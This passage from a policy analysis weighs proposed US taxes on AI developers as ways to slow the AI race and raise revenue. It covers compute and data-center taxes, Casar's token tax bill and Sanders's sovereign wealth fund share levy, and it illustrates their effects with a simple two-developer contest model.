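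This result weakens an objection from Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, who write that a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. They see a general conflict between slowing AI and raising money. In the contest, however, a higher rate slows AI more and also raises more money. A 100 percent tax would halve the computing that Alder and Birch buy and raise $12.50 from each. The prize determines how much they are willing to pay in total, and the tax only changes how much of that goes to computing rather than to the tax.

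Real developers have more ways to respond. They could hire more researchers to find cheaper training methods. The government would then collect less, and the race would continue through spending on research. Gordon and Patel's objection is strongest here, and the contest can't settle it because the contest has only one kind of spending.

The proposals in Congress are much weaker than a 10 percent compute tax. In an op-ed announced in *Warren for TIME* (2026), Sen. Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy used by data centers that power AI. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which Rep. Andrea Salinas introduced in the House in August 2026, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by any data center above 1 megawatt, whether or not the center runs AI.

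A data center that drew 1 gigawatt all year would pay about $88 million in tax. If renting that much AI computing costs $10 billion a year, the tax would add less than 1 percent to that cost. It would raise money from the day it took effect, without giving a developer much reason to cancel a training run.

Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft white paper on August 6 proposing an excise tax on new data centers, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) reports that the rate would be in the low single digits. Wyden would also deny data centers some existing tax breaks. The Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space* says the five-page plan doesn't specify how much operators would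 pay. Taxing only new data centers would favor companies that already have plenty of capacity, so it could protect the leaders from newer rivals.

These taxes would mostly fall on cloud suppliers, who would try to pass them on to developers. For contracts already signed, passing them on may change who pays but not how much computing anyone buys. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an early version of the prospectus, that Anthropic had to pay for about 80 percent of its $518 billion in planned spending even if it didn't use the computing. A compute tax would raise money from those contracts, but it could slow the race only by affecting new ones.

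ITIF objects that a compute tax would make AI more expensive to deploy, especially for small firms, and so slow productivity gains from AI. A government that cared only about racing could reduce this problem by exempting the computing that serves customers. Anthropic would still pay most of the tax, because at most 27 percent of its computing spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. An exemption would give Anthropic a reason to classify as much computing as possible as serving customers.

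ITIF also argues that the tax would push investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, and points to new data centers in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Few companies would move just to avoid a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Moving would save them far more if the tax were 10 percent of their compute bill, so a tax that covered only data centers in the United States could lose much of its base. Taxing the computing that American developers buy anywhere in the world would address this, but it wouldn't reach Chinese developers.

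In the contest, leaving one rival untaxed puts the other at a modest disadvantage. If only Alder pays the 10 percent tax, it buys $22.70 of computing while Birch still buys $24.90, and Alder's chance of winning falls from 50 to just under 48 percent. ITIF is right that the untaxed rival would barely slow down, but the taxed developer would slow down, so it's too strong to claim that the tax only moves investment elsewhere.

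### Tokens and revenue

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) would tax what AI companies sell. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The bill dates from August 6, 2026, when the House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it before then.

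A covered company would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its AI revenue. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that these rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and increase when it rises above that level. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking for work, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. An ordinary recession would also raise the tax, because the increase doesn't depend on whether AI caused the job losses. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

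Rep. Greg Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the two calculations stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. PolicyRisk describes the first calculation as covering the market value of tokens that a company processes, which could include free services. If free use of ChatGPT counts, OpenAI would pay on tokens rather than revenue once the tokens' market value exceeded 1.5 times its AI revenue, or about $19.6 billion in 2025. But Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens companies sell, which would exclude free use.

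A training run brings in no revenue, so a revenue tax adds nothing to its immediate cost, but the tax does reduce what the finished model will earn. A 3 percent tax takes a tenth of a developer's profit if it eventually makes 30 cents on each dollar of revenue, and 30 percent if it makes only 10 cents. In the contest, a tax that takes a tenth of the prize lowers each developer's spending by a tenth, from $25 to $22.50, because developers can't deduct their race costs from taxable revenue.

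Linking the rate to unemployment could strengthen this effect. A developer would probably win its largest prize if AI does much of people's work, which is also when the rate is most likely to be high. But no single developer could lower the rate much by holding back, because unemployment depends on all developers' actions and on the rest of the economy.

All this assumes that developers bear the tax. If they raise prices by 3 percent and keep their customers, the prize hardly changes. Anthropic might be able to do this while customers want more computing than it can provide. It would be harder for a company that competes with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under Casar's bill, a company that uses an open-weight model pays the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

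Nobody has good estimates of how much of the tax developers could pass on to customers. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls for economic modeling of this and of the loss from discouraging AI use. Gordon and Patel warn that costs could spread through the economy because so many businesses use AI to produce other things. Bunn and Muresiano argue that token and compute taxes are counterproductive because they penalize the adoption of new technology. If developers passed the tax on, this objection would be stronger, and the tax would be less effective against racing because it would fall on customers, who don't control the race.

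In an op-ed for the American Prospect, Rep. Greg Casar called for an AI tax that would both slow job losses and fund a jobs program, two goals that Gordon and Patel consider hard to combine. At 3 percent, the tax would probably do more to fund the program than to slow job losses. According to Osmonbekov, Dario Amodei has himself suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI use and said it wasn't in his economic interest. He presumably doesn't expect a tax of that size to ruin Anthropic.

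Developers would find it harder to avoid a token tax by moving abroad than to avoid a data center tax that way. The position paper notes that a tax at the point of sale applies where the customer is, wherever the model runs. An American tax could therefore cover a foreign developer's sales in the United States, although the paper also lists enforcement problems, such as checking how many tokens a company processed. Sales to customers in other countries would be harder to tax without giving American developers a reason to move.

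### Taking shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require large AI companies to issue new shares to the government until it owned 50 percent of each company. The shares would go into a public fund. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips, large models or advanced robotics, so it is much broader than the tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that some reports describe. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business within 90 days.

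The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but this bill too will lapse in January, and President Trump could veto a new version.

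A one-time share levy needn't change a company's decision about its next training run. Suppose Alder is worth $1 billion and the government has just taken half its shares, leaving the private owners with shares worth $500 million. Alder can now spend $100 million of its cash on a run that will bring in $125 million on average. The company would gain $25 million on average, and half of that would go to the private owners. They would still want the run, because the government would bear half the cost as well as take half the proceeds.

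But Sanders's levy recurs, although news reports call it a one-time tax. Whenever a company issues new shares later, it must give the government an equal number for free. If Alder sold $100 million of new shares to pay for the same run, the company would be worth $1.125 billion afterwards. The government would own half of that, $562.5 million, and the new investors would own $100 million. The original private owners would have $462.5 million, $37.5 million less than before the run. They would break even only if the $100 million run brought in $200 million.

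The bill would leave spending from existing cash mostly untaxed and tax spending that needs new shareholders very heavily. Anthropic, with well over $200 billion after its listing, could keep training for a while without selling shares. OpenAI is less able to, because it depends on new funding rounds. Both would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares. The rule also covers shares that employees receive when their awards vest, so developers would find it cheaper to pay staff in cash, if they had enough.

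An annual levy lowers the prize even for a company that never sells another share. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. The original owners would keep 88 percent of their stake after five years and 78 percent after ten. Someone who buys new shares today has to expect these later payments, which a buyer would not face after a true one-time levy.

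This kind of levy is hardest on developers that have to wait for their profit. In the earlier example, two companies will each earn $100 billion a year forever, one starting next year and the other in year 6. Altman's levy would lower the first company's value from $790 billion to $616 billion, or 22 percent, and the second's from $490 billion to $337 billion, or 31 percent. The second loses a larger percentage because its owners give up shares in all the years before the profit arrives. A higher profit tax would take the same percentage from both, so a yearly share levy is much better suited to influencing decisions in the loss-making phase.

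The rate matters a great deal. *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2022) proposes a yearly tax of only 0.2 percent on large companies based in G20 countries, which they could pay in shares. On OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, the tax would come to $2.5 billion a year, but in the same example it would lower the two companies' values by only about 2 and 3 percent. Because the tax would also cover other industries and countries, AI investors would have fewer ways to avoid it by moving their money.

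A common objection to taxes like these is that private companies are hard to value, and Anthropic's listing shows why. In late September 2026 the private market valued it at $1.32 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked*. When it listed in November, valuations ranged from $1.1 trillion to about $2 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports early analyst estimates from a fair value of $92 a share to a two-year target of $155. A 2.5 percent cash levy could have been between $27.5 billion and $50 billion, depending on the valuation date and method.

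Paying in shares avoids most of this problem, because 2.5 percent of the shares is the same fraction of the company at any price. The government would need a valuation only to decide which companies are large enough to pay. Sanders's bill uses receipts as its threshold, so it doesn't need a valuation even for that.

It is less clear what the government can do with the shares. Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion, and his bill lets Congress spend 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. Loss-making developers are unlikely to pay dividends, so the money would have to come from profitable chipmakers and cloud companies, or from shares the fund chose to sell. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* responds to worries about a fall in AI shares by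 noting that the companies would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still lose value.

The Center Square reports warnings that the levy would drive AI companies offshore. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by treating many foreign companies that acquire an American developer as American, for example when the developer's former owners hold most of the acquiring company's shares. That would make it hard for OpenAI to avoid the levy by reincorporating abroad. But researchers could still leave to start a new company in London or Singapore, and investors who expect to lose half their stake in an American startup might prefer to fund the foreign one.

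Taking shares could also reduce the influence that comes with winning, a part of the untaxed stake that no profit tax can reach. The bill would require companies to hand over equity in proportion to each class of shares, including special voting shares. Its wording seems to entitle the government to an equivalent of the Anthropic founders' special share, and of another that lets an independent trust elect four of the seven directors. The founders could then no longer outvote everyone else, so winning would bring them less influence as well as less money.

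The fund's representatives on each board could put public safety ahead of profit, and might insist on more testing before a release. But the bill forbids the fund from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. Even if the government owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, it would not be allowed to use its votes to make them slow down together.
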